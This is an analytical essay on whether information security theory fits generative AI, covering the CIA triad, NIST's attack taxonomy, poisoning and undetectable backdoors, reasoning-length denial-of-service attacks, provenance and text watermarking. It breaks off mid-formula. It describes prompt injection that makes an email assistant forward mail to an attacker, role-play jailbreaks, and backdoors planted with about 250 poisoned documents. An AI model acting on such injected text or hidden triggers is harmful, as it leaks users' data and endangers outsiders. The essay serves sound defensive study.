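# Do Information Security Theories Apply to Generative AI?

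## What the question asks, and how generative systems differ from predictive ones

Information security is the study of how to protect information and computer systems from people who want to read, alter, block or misuse them. Its theories cover what deserves protection, how to build systems that protect it, how attackers get round that protection, and how ordinary users respond to threats. Most of these theories were built around programs with one fixed job, statistical models that return a label or a score, or human beings. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, organisations have deployed many systems that fit none of these descriptions well. These systems write text and take in pictures and sound, and some choose their next action without human direction. How much of the older theory still holds for them is an open question.

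### What a security theory does

A security theory is a conditional claim that if engineers build a system in a certain way, and an attacker can do only certain things, then a certain bad event will not happen, or will happen rarely. A security policy is a statement of which actions and information flows are permitted, and a threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A bank's policy might let tellers view the balance of the customer in front of them but not change it, and its threat model might include a dishonest teller but not a gang that has bribed the whole IT department. The policy is needed to distinguish a breach from ordinary use. The threat model is needed because no system can be secure against an attacker with unlimited abilities.

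The theories fall into three families. Theories of secure systems are about how to build them, and include least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. Theories of attacks on learned models, a field called adversarial machine learning, are about how programs that learned their behaviour from data fail when an attacker chooses the data or the inputs. Theories of human security behaviour are about why people heed or ignore warnings, and why they follow or break their employer's rules. Much of the work on human behaviour comes from information systems, the academic field that studies how organisations use computing. *Securing Digital Assets*, a curation of security research from the field's journal MIS Quarterly, covers 57 articles, and a sister journal, MISQE (2025), has published work on balancing fear and confidence in employees.

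Some families of theory make firmer claims than others. In cryptography, researchers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold however much computing power the attacker has. Developers of machine-learning systems mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. The theory of attacks on learned models therefore had few proofs even before anyone applied it to generative AI.

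### A loan classifier and an email assistant

A predictive AI model returns a label, score or forecast from a set of outputs fixed in advance. For example, a bank might train a classifier to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The training data are past loans, each with a row of figures (income, existing debt, years in the job, missed payments) and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The trained classifier is a function $f$ that takes a new application $x$ and returns a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of default. Ordinary code then compares that number with a threshold, say 0.08, and accepts or declines the application. Vassilev and colleagues note that most predictive models learn only a decision boundary, which in this example is the surface separating applications that look like past defaults from those that look like past repayments.

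Generative AI is a model that produces new text, images, sound or code, with no fixed list of possible outputs. A language model, the commonest kind, works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product of many small predictions:

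$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The context window is the span of input and output tokens that the model can take into account at once. It can hold more than words. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train multimodal models on paired data, such as text with images, so that the models can map one medium into another.

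An agent is a generative model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. The surrounding software repeatedly prompts the model, runs any function call in the output, and puts the result into the next prompt. For example, a user might type "deal with the messages about the Leeds conference" to an email assistant, which then searches the inbox, opens four messages, drafts two replies and sends them.

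### Four differences

The bank can list every output its classifier may return and test what its software does with each. Nobody can do that for the assistant, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (an illustrative figure) allows $50{,}000^{200}$, or about $10^{940}$, possible sequences of 200 tokens. The assistant's output is also harder to evaluate. Over enough loans, repayment records show whether the classifier's scores were accurate, but no single scale can grade an email that is accurate, rude and legally binding and also reveals a colleague's salary. Unlike a default probability, the assistant's output can also trigger actions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an application may turn a model's text into part of a web page, or into a command that runs without human supervision.

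The inputs also differ. The classifier's income field holds a number. An applicant can enter a false figure, but no figure can change the task the classifier performs. The assistant's context window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the text of emails from strangers in a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. Prompt injection is content that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to instruct the model.

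The two systems also get their tasks differently. The labels on past loans and the measure of error that training minimises define the classifier's task, so the bank must retrain the classifier to change it. The assistant gets its task at run time, in ordinary language, first from the developer's system prompt and then from what the user types. Ordinary language is imprecise. "Tidy up my inbox" could mean archive or delete, and the user may not have decided which. Engineers verify a conventional program by comparing it with a specification, but the closest thing the assistant has to a specification is a sentence that two sensible people would read differently.

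Finally, the assistant chooses its own steps. A loan decision is one call to the model followed by one comparison, and a reviewer can see that order in the code. The assistant determines the order of its steps as it works, and each message it opens can change what it does next. Nobody can say beforehand exactly which messages, contacts and functions the assistant will need for the Leeds conference.

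These four properties often occur together, but a system can have some without the others. Generative models can do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable. In a draft outline of security controls, NIST (2026) lists among its predictive uses software that scans résumés and forecasts how well each candidate will do. Suppose a firm builds that screener on a language model and permits only a score from 1 to 10. The output is now closed, but the applicants' free text still arrives in the same channel as the firm's instructions. A chatbot without tools has open-ended output but takes no action outside the conversation. Knowing that a system is "generative" is therefore not enough to decide whether a theory fits it. A theory could handle open-ended text and still fail because it needs instructions and data to arrive separately.

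### Four questions for any theory

A theory's assumptions are often implicit, because the people who worked it out had a particular sort of system in front of them. Four questions bring them into the open:

1. What does the theory protect?
2. What boundary does it assume between the trusted and the untrusted?
3. Does it require someone to specify acceptable behaviour in advance?
4. What attacker does it assume?

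These questions are fairly easy to answer for the loan classifier. The bank wants to protect past borrowers' records, the accuracy of the scores, the availability of the service, and the model itself, which cost money to build. The boundary runs around the model and the code that calls it, with the application form outside. The training data is a second entry point, because a fraudster who can slip invented loans into the bank's records can influence the model long before anyone submits an application.

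The bank can mostly specify acceptable behaviour, because the output is a number between 0 and 1 and the rule for using it is written down. But there are gaps. When someone applies, nobody knows whether they will default, so the bank can check accuracy only across many loans. And if the bank requires that a small change to an application not flip the decision, someone has to define "small".

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by goal, capability and knowledge, a scheme that suits the classifier well. An applicant who tries different figures until one passes controls the input but knows almost nothing about the model, so the attack is black-box. A former employee with full knowledge of the training data and architecture is a white-box attacker. Gray-box attackers fall between the two, such as someone who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

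The assistant has access to the user's mailbox, and keeping that mailbox secret is a familiar security goal. But the assistant also writes in the user's name, and recipients will take its messages as the user's word, so the user's reputation and authority are also at stake. The company that supplies the model has its own interest in restrictions meant to stop the model from producing harmful material. Vassilev and colleagues treat circumventing such restrictions as a separate attacker goal, which they call misuse enablement.

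A trusted system prompt and an untrusted email from a stranger sit in the same context window, where no conventional mechanism enforces the boundary between them. The boundary between the model and the code that carries out its actions can still be enforced in the usual way. When the assistant tries to send a message, ordinary code receives the request and can refuse it. Whether a given security theory applies depends largely on which of these two boundaries it relies on.

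Acceptable behaviour can only partly be specified in advance. "Never send attachments outside the company without asking" is a rule that a programmer can write and a program can check, but "Reply sensibly to my landlord" is not. The same action can also be right or wrong depending on what the user had in mind. Forwarding an invoice to an accountant is part of the job, while forwarding it to a stranger is a leak, and only the user may know which of them a new address belongs to. It can also be unclear whose policy applies. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, more than in predictive AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Each of these organisations has its own idea of acceptable behaviour, as does the user.

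Anyone who can email the user could attack the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for the power to alter material that the model will read later, and they describe a hostile message that induces an assistant to forward mail to the attacker's inbox. The victim is often the system's own user, but in other cases the user is the attacker and tries to persuade the model to ignore its supplier's restrictions. Anyone applying a theory that assumes one adversary outside one boundary therefore has to specify which of these people is the adversary.

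### The argument so far

Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *Generative AI Security*, that existing security approaches fall short for generative AI. They said that security techniques generally assume systems are modular and highly predictable, so that an engineer can replace one component and know exactly how the change will affect the whole. They argued that generative systems do not meet these assumptions, and that attacks on them would resemble social engineering (tricking an organisation's staff into a mistake) more than precise technical exploits.

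They considered the standard tools in turn. They expected access control, which requires somebody to decide which data and functions a program may use, to be typically difficult or impossible to set up because users ask assistants for all sorts of things. Sandboxing runs a program in isolation, but an assistant connected to a web browser and live services cannot be very isolated. Parameterized queries, which defend against SQL injection, confine the user's text to the data slots of a command written beforehand. A language model often has to infer its instructions from data, as when a user shows it a few worked examples, and a fixed set of commands would remove the flexibility people want. Patching is difficult because a model's abilities are entangled in its weights, the numbers learned during training, so repairing one behaviour may disturb others. Filters and blacklists also work poorly,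 since an attacker can rephrase, misspell or translate a prompt.

The paper provides a useful list of problems but little evidence, since it offers examples and expectations and reports no experiments on the tools in question. Its premise about predictability also seems too strong. By the paper's own description, a sandbox stops malicious software from harming the rest of the system, and it would be of little use if it worked only on software whose behaviour one could predict. An AI assistant is hard to sandbox because a useful one needs so many permissions to act outside the sandbox. The paper's interim advice, to keep models from taking sensitive actions such as spending money or disclosing secrets, is itself a coarse form of access control. The paper does acknowledge that some high-level principles may transfer.

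A year later, the NIST taxonomy took a middle position. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive and generative AI separately, but the two classifications overlap heavily. Both include corrupted training data, corrupted models and model theft, as well as attackers' aims of compromising availability, integrity and privacy. The generative classification adds misuse. Their advice to application designers is traditional and sound. They suggest assuming that prompt injection can happen, splitting work between models with different permissions, and letting models access untrustworthy data only through well-defined interfaces.

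NIST has since leaned further towards continuity. Its January 2026 outline maps the attack taxonomy onto SP 800-53, the agency's existing catalogue of security controls, and then tailors the controls to each use. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), uses the name that a September 2026 executive order substituted for "AI". It lists separate sets of controls for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents and groups of agents, all aimed at confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is unclear how much tailoring the controls will need. One control for predictive systems restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A bank can accept that restriction for loan applications, but the same control, applied unchanged to the email assistant, would stop it from reading mail from strangers, which is a large part of its purpose.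 NIST plans to publish the controls for predictive systems first and those for agents, which are the harder cases, last, with the series to be final in 2027.

Information systems scholars have asked for more ambitious work on generative AI. In October 2024, Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *MIS Quarterly Special Issue on Artificial Intelligence*, invited papers on generative AI and information assurance, which they take to include security, privacy and data quality. They wanted new frameworks, theories or methodologies, and research that goes beyond traditional approaches. Jarzębowicz and colleagues, who reviewed 28 literature reviews and research agendas on generative AI, regard it as a qualitatively different class of artefact and ask for design principles suited to probabilistic systems. Their review covers information systems as a whole, and security is only one part of it.

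An invitation like this shows that editors suspect a gap, but it does not establish that one exists. *Managing AI*, an earlier call for papers from MIS Quarterly, already treated how far the field's knowledge applies to AI, and which of its assumptions AI falsifies, as open questions. The editors of the newer special issue scheduled final decisions for February 28, 2027.

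## Confidentiality, integrity and availability when the system produces content

The CIA triad is the standard list of what information security protects: confidentiality, integrity and availability. These goals are easy to define for stored data, such as the bank's table of past loans. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the table. Integrity means that nobody changes it without permission and that no accident, such as a failing disk, corrupts it. Availability means that people with permission can use it when they need it. An auditor can check any of these by comparing what happened with a list of permissions or an earlier copy, without judging whether the data is true. If a clerk mistypes an income on the day of the loan, the wrong figure can therefore stay in the table for years without violating integrity.

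The goals changed meaning when researchers applied them to classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation against a predictive model as deliberate interference that makes the model perform poorly on its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. A fraudster who finds a set of figures that gets a bad application accepted has violated integrity in this sense, even though the model is unchanged. Availability changed less and refers to timely and reliable access to the service. The field tends to replace "confidentiality" with "privacy", which covers both secrets about the model, such as its weights, and information about the people in the training data.

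For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues keep nearly the same definition of an integrity violation but replace "predictions" with "output". Nobody can fully specify an email assistant's output in advance, so the definition now depends on an objective that may never have been written down.

### NIST's two lists of attacks

The NIST taxonomy indexes attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. Poisoning, which appears in both indexes, corrupts a model during training through its data or parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Evasion alters an input so that a trained model makes a mistake, and an energy-latency attack makes a model waste time and electricity. Membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In a direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, while in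 an indirect one the attacker plants text that the model later reads.

| Heading | In both lists | Predictive list only | Generative list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | data poisoning | model poisoning, clean-label poisoning, energy-latency attacks | direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning | evasion, black-box evasion, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, model poisoning | data poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
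| Privacy | membership inference | model extraction, data reconstruction, property inference | direct and indirect prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, prompt extraction, training-data attacks, data extraction, leaks from user interactions, compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse | none | none | direct prompt injection |
| Supply chain | model poisoning | none | none |

Some attacks only appear to be lost, because the generative index leaves out model extraction and increased computation while the taxonomy's diagram of generative attacks still includes them. Clean-label attacks are missing because they assume that the attacker can insert training examples but cannot control their labels. A language model has no separate labels during its main training. The next word of the text serves as the right answer, so whoever writes the text also writes the label. Evasion has no entry because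 there is no fixed label to flip, although attackers use similar search methods to find prompts that produce a chosen response.

Most of what is new comes from prompt injection, which appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A hostile message could make the email assistant leak mail, misreport what the landlord wrote or stop searching. The triad sorts attacks by their consequences, but prompt injection can have any of them, so an engineer can't assign one defence to each goal and expect to have covered everything.

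The only new goal is misuse, which means deliberately getting around the owner's technical restrictions on a model's output, such as a system prompt or extra training that uses human ratings to steer the model away from certain replies. A prompt that gets past these restrictions is called a jailbreak. Someone who can adjust the model's parameters may also be able to train it to stop refusing. Vassilev and colleagues don't specify which content counts as harmful, because the same techniques tend to work whatever the developer is trying to prevent.

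A generative model's output can itself be dangerous, and the person it endangers may have nothing to do with the system. The loan classifier has no equivalent risk, because showing an applicant an output of 0.07 does not harm a stranger.

### Poisoned training data

In a generative system, integrity can fail in the training data, the model or the output. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make roughly this division in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*.

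Developers collect training text from a huge range of websites. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Cryptographic hashes, the classical defence, work well against this. The publisher computes a hash of each page, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the content changes, and the downloader checks that the downloaded page has the same hash. But the check doesn't help if the page already contained malicious content when the publisher computed its hash.

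Earlier work on poisoning the main training stage assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the corpus. Under that assumption, if an attack needs a share $p$ of $N$ documents, the attacker has to plant $pN$ hostile documents, so a larger corpus is harder to poison.

Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to install a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text with poisoned documents mixed in. The number of documents needed hardly changed with scale, and about 250 were enough for every size of model. In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the ratio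 of poisoned to clean text and the position of the poison in the training run. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage of training.

Suppose each of the 250 documents had 1,000 tokens (a round figure for illustration). The poison would make up about one token in 24,000 in the smallest corpus and about one in a million in the largest. An attack that had to poison 0.1% of the largest corpus would need 260 million tokens.

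The result has limits. The backdoor in the main experiments made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker. The largest commercial models are far bigger than 13 billion parameters. The experiments also started with poisoned training data, so they don't show how easily an attacker could get the poison past a developer's filters. Later safety training might remove some backdoors, though Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which others survived it. Even so, the percentage of clean data now looks like a poor measure of integrity.

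### Unchanged weights and unknown behaviour

A firm that downloads a model can check the hash of the weights file against the one its developer published. If they match, the firm can be confident that nobody altered the file between publication and download. The match is no evidence of how the model behaves, because the hashes would also match if the developer had trained the model on poisoned text.

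The firm might then try to test the model for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for classifiers this can fail completely. Their construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign messages that anyone can verify but nobody else can forge. A malicious trainer starts with an honest classifier $f$ and builds a second one, $\tilde f$, which checks whether small details of the input encode a valid signature. If they do, $\tilde f$ returns the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it returns $f(x)$. For any efficient tester $T$ that can only submit inputs and look at the answers,

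$$\left|\Pr[T^{f}=1]-\Pr[T^{\tilde f}=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of the key and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $\lambda$. A tester who found even one input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature.

Inspecting the weights doesn't always reveal a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, and it stays hidden from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker can follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

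These theorems are about classifiers, and the second covers only particular algorithms. They don't show that any deployed language model contains such a backdoor. They also rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, so a tester with unlimited computing power could in principle detect the backdoors, although Vassilev and colleagues describe them as information-theoretically undetectable. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Goldwasser and other colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them.

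The firm should keep checking hashes, because this stops a real attack. It should also follow Vassilev and colleagues' advice to treat the model as an untrusted component, and build the application to limit the damage a hostile output can do.

### A fabricated citation when nobody attacked

Suppose the email assistant helps a researcher draft a grant application and cites an article that doesn't exist, with plausible authors and a DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give articles. Has the system's integrity failed, even though nobody attacked it?

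When an AI assistant gives a researcher an invented citation, it doesn't violate integrity under NIST's definition, which requires deliberate interference and leaves out inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. The definition for stored data does cover accidents, but it doesn't apply either, because the citation has no earlier, correct version that could have been corrupted. Yet if a hostile web page had induced the assistant to invent the same citation, NIST would count it as an integrity violation, even though the researcher would see the same text.

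Villa and colleagues offer a precise way to separate the two. They use a predicate $\phi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result})$, which is true when a result is correct, useful and harmless. A system is *p-complete* if, with no adversary interfering, $\phi$ holds with probability at least $p$. In the security game, an adversary with stated powers (such as seeing the model, corrupting its training data or planting text in its context) wins by making $\phi$ false. The game excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The adversary's advantage is

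$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{adversary wins}] - (1-p),$$

and the system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above some small $\varepsilon$. If an assistant fabricates references in 5% of ordinary requests, and an attacker can raise that to 40%, the advantage is 0.35. The original 5% is a failure of completeness.

The distinction is useful, but the advantage can mislead on its own. A system that always fails has $p = 0$, so no attacker can make it worse, and it counts as perfectly secure. Any report of the advantage should therefore include $p$. Villa and colleagues also acknowledge that no program can implement $\phi$. Their informal account of integrity is broader than the game because it includes preventing incorrect or unreliable responses.

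*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) provides some evidence on how often models fabricate references under attack, drawing on 12,180 trials with seven AI architectures. When adversarial prompts pushed the models to be authoritative, the median rate of invalid DOIs among those supplied was 93%. Defensive instructions had a median effect of zero. These figures come from the attack condition, so they do not estimate how often models fabricate references in ordinary use.

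It seems best to call an invented citation an accuracy failure when nobody provoked it, and to reserve "integrity" for cases where somebody interfered or the output corrupts something else. If the assistant writes an invented figure into the firm's accounts, the accounts lose their integrity in the traditional sense, even without an attacker. The same defence may well work in both cases, since looking up the DOI catches an invented reference whatever caused it. Establishing whether an existing document is authentic is a separate problem, for which watermarks (hidden marks in generated content) are one proposed solution.

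### Runaway computation and useless answers

Theories of availability already cover attackers who use up a system's resources, and they apply well to generative AI. Because a language model runs once per token, a longer reply takes more computation. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give attackers more opportunity to increase that computation because the length of the reasoning depends on the input. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3.

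An attacker can make this much worse. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) presents altered inputs that increase computation without making the answers less accurate. These inputs also worked on commercial models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. An operator who monitors only answer quality would not notice the attack, while other users wait longer. Some of these attacks use prompts that look like gibberish, so a filter can catch them by measuring how improbable the text is. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) points out this weakness in earlier attacks and aims for prompts that don't stand out.

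*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that the ReasoningBomb attack produced replies averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times the length for ordinary queries. It also reports that another attack, AutoDoS, increased response time more than 250-fold without access to the model's internals. The survey cautions that when an attack runs to the operator's output limit, the limit largely determines the slowdown. If a normal reply takes 100 tokens and the operator allows 25,000, the attack can lengthen it by a factor of 250, and halving the limit would halve that factor. So the two figures don't show that AutoDoS is about forty times more powerful than ReasoningBomb.

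Limits on output and on each customer's use are old remedies that also help here. They can limit the damage from a poisoned model. The survey describes an attack that corrupted under 1% of the training data and, when triggered, made the model write without stopping. The behaviour persisted after safety training. A cap stops the output, but it also cuts off legitimate users with hard problems.

Silent degradation fits the old theory less well, because a system can respond promptly to every request and still be useless. Vassilev and colleagues list hostile text that tells a model it may not use its search function, or that makes it replace letters with lookalike characters so that later software fails. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works, counts useless results as an availability failure, alongside drained resources and the cost of wasted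 tokens.

Aydin defines "cognitive availability" as keeping the quality of reasoning above a usable threshold. In his trials, flooding a model with irrelevant material made its replies wordy and short on useful content, which he measured partly by counting actionable items per token. The attack had a median success rate of 93%, and defensive instructions reduced it by about two-thirds in the median case.

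Someone has to set the threshold, which is difficult because an operator can't measure usefulness, unlike uptime, without knowing what users want. Availability in this sense also overlaps with integrity. If a flooded assistant produces a vague summary of a contract, its availability has suffered. But when the summary omits exactly the clause the other party wanted to hide, the attacker has steered the output, and integrity is the better label. An operator who sees only the summary may be unable to tell which happened.

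### Is the triad enough?

A subscriber might log in to a chatbot as usual and use a role-play prompt to get working instructions for building a bomb. By the definitions for stored data, nothing has gone wrong, because the user had permission to use the service, no file changed, and the answer arrived promptly. The instructions may not be confidential either, since they could be in a public library. The people at risk have no account with the service and no data in it.

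Aydin's proposal, CIA+TA, adds trust and autonomy to the triad. Trust means justified confidence in what an AI system claims to know, and autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they use one. Neither addition helps much with the bomb instructions, because they are accurate and the user has made up his own mind. To cover this case, CIA+TA has to rely on Aydin's broader definition of integrity, which includes legitimate inputs designed to corrupt a model's reasoning.

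The additions fit other harms better, such as a fabricated citation or a manager who approves whatever the system recommends. But there is little evidence for making them security goals. Aydin, an independent researcher, supports autonomy with a study of 151 people in which a three-minute lesson improved security-relevant decisions by 7.87 percentage points. This result supports training people, but it doesn't show that autonomy should be a security goal alongside confidentiality. His mechanisms for trust, such as tracing sources and checking claims independently, could serve the integrity of output equally well. His most useful finding holds whether or not the additions count as security goals. When attackers planted false statements in the context, instructions to verify those statements increased errors by as much as 135% in one architecture.

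Moia and colleagues reject NIST's misuse category and classify jailbreaks under integrity. They concede that a jailbreak may leave the model's file unchanged, but argue that it breaks the safeguards and makes the model behave differently from how its developers programmed it. On this view, the bomb case is an integrity violation. But integrity could then cover almost anything, since a model that leaks secrets or stops answering also behaves differently from how its developers intended. Misuse also remains in their tables, which list "LLM misuse" as the attacker's goal for all 28 integrity threats.

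Villa and colleagues also keep the triad and classify jailbreaks under integrity, but their formalism hardly depends on the classification. The bomb instructions make $\phi$ false, so the user wins the security game. The same reply to an innocent question would count against completeness. Leaks and outages likewise become conditions in $\phi$, and the three goals mainly explain why a result might be unacceptable. Somebody still has to decide what $\phi$ contains, and Villa and colleagues observe that users, developers and regulators may disagree, and that without regulation the developer's view prevails.

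A result about training data gives one reason to put confidentiality inside $\phi$. In a standard test, the attacker chooses all but one of the training records and two candidates for the last one, then tries to tell from the trained model which candidate was used. Villa and colleagues argue that if no attacker can do better than chance, a model trained to classify cats and dogs can't tell a cat from a dog. This is because correctly labelled records can be replaced with mislabelled ones, one at a time. If each swap changes an observer's chance of telling the models apart by at most $\delta$, then $n$ swaps change it by at most $n\delta$. When $\delta$ is small enough, a model trained on correct labels is practically indistinguishable from one trained on reversed labels.

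A standard that strict does create a conflict. Developers can choose a looser one with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the distribution of a computation's output. The model can then learn from the data as a whole while revealing little about any one record. Villa and colleagues prefer to identify the confidential material and keep it out of the training data or the results, but a person or another model must be able to recognise it.

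NIST's separate misuse category also has a gap, because the bomb case counts as a violation only if the owner had imposed a restriction and the user deliberately got round it. Without that restriction, the same instructions would violate nothing on the list. Still, there is a good practical reason to keep misuse separate from integrity. Giving the user's instructions more authority than an email's makes sense when a hostile email hijacks the assistant, because the defender is protecting the user from an outsider. Giving them more authority makes things worse when a subscriber asks for bomb-making instructions, because the defender is then protecting outsiders from the user.

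## Authenticity and provenance of generated content

Looking up a citation can expose it as invented, but a lookup can't show where a photograph or an email came from. Digital signatures are the classical tool for establishing origin. They provide authenticity, which is evidence of who signed a message and whether it has changed since.

### What a signature proves

A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message $m$, software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature $\sigma$ from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check whether $\sigma$ matches $m$. Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an efficient attacker, even after collecting signatures on messages of their own choosing, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. The reader must also know who owns the public key and trust the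 owner to have kept the private key secret.

This definition applies unchanged to synthetic content because it does not depend on how $m$ was produced. For the same reason, a valid signature is no evidence that a photograph depicts a real event or that a person wrote a text. Suppose the email assistant tells the user's landlord that the boiler has broken and attaches a picture. The user's mail server signs the message, and the landlord's software accepts the signature. The software would also accept it if the user had never read the message or if an image generator had made the picture.

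*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which criminals take over a real account and use a model to write in its owner's style. These messages pass the technical sender checks and lack the clumsy phrasing that staff learn to look for. The signature scheme still works as designed, but it can't protect recipients once someone other than the owner controls the account.

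Voices have proved less reliable as proof of identity. An organisation that recognises people by voice assumes that voices are hard to copy. But people reveal their voices whenever they speak, whereas the owner of a private key can use it without revealing it. The same review reports that the VALL-E system can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and that voice-verification systems have error rates of up to 23% against high-quality synthetic speech.

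### Signed records and what happens when they disappear

Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and what was done to it. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program that supports the standard writes a note of how it made the file, adds a hash of the content, signs both and stores them in the file's metadata. An editing program can add its own signed entry. The reader's software checks the signatures and recomputes the hash, which won't match if the content was changed without a record.

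Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company attaches provenance notes, called Content Credentials, to files its Claude models produce. Camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software use the same standard. The notes are limited to the event they record, so a camera that photographs a synthetic image on a screen will sign an accurate record of taking a photograph, but that record will not show that the image is synthetic.

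The provenance record is also easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata. A screenshot is a new file, so the reader's software finds no record, as with a photograph taken before the standard existed, and doesn't report a broken signature.

How much it matters that a provenance record can be removed depends on who wants the record to survive. If a news editor requires a valid record from a camera, a forger gains nothing by removing one. But if the record is meant to show that a picture is synthetic, the forger wants it gone and can remove it in seconds. Signature schemes don't protect against this removal, because they only defend against people who add false records.

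Signed records seem better suited to showing that content is genuine than to exposing fakes. An editor who accepts only signed content would also reject honest witnesses whose phones don't support the signing standard. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* argues that provenance depends on coordination between institutions, which current governance does not yet provide.

### A watermark made of word choices

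A watermark avoids the problem of lost metadata by putting the mark in the content itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme for text that works as follows:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list" containing a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a "red list" containing the rest.
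3. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's score for every green token, which makes green tokens more likely.
4. The software picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities and repeats the process.

Someone who knows the hash function and its key can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green about $\gamma T$ times in $T$ tokens. With $G$ green tokens, the test statistic is

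$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green tokens, and the green list covers half the vocabulary. In unmarked text, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.07$, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.2$. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of $z = 4$, which would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 human-written texts.

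The text in this example is barely above the threshold, and two fewer green tokens would lower $z$ to 3.96. Marked text usually has a larger margin. In tests with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200 and detected 98.4% of the marked texts. An editor would have to turn about 31 green tokens red to bring the average text below the threshold.

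Most of the misses were texts with low entropy, meaning that the model had few likely options for the next word. When the model is reproducing a memorized passage, $\delta$ rarely changes which word it picks. The detector can also wrongly flag human text that repeats a phrase whose second word happens to be green, although it can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase once.

Changing one character of a signed text invalidates the signature, whereas a good watermark survives light editing. If someone deleted the word "not" from a watermarked paragraph of medical advice, the detector would still find the watermark. A watermark is therefore evidence of where a text came from, but it doesn't show whether the text has been changed since the model produced it.

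### Hiding the mark

The green list changes the model's output, so a user could in principle notice it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a developer could avoid this. In their definition, a watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the original, even by sending it many prompts and choosing each one in light of earlier replies. In symbols, for any efficient tester $T$ without the secret key $sk$,

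$$\left|\Pr[T^{\mathrm{Model}}=1]-\Pr[T^{\mathrm{Wat}_{sk}}=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

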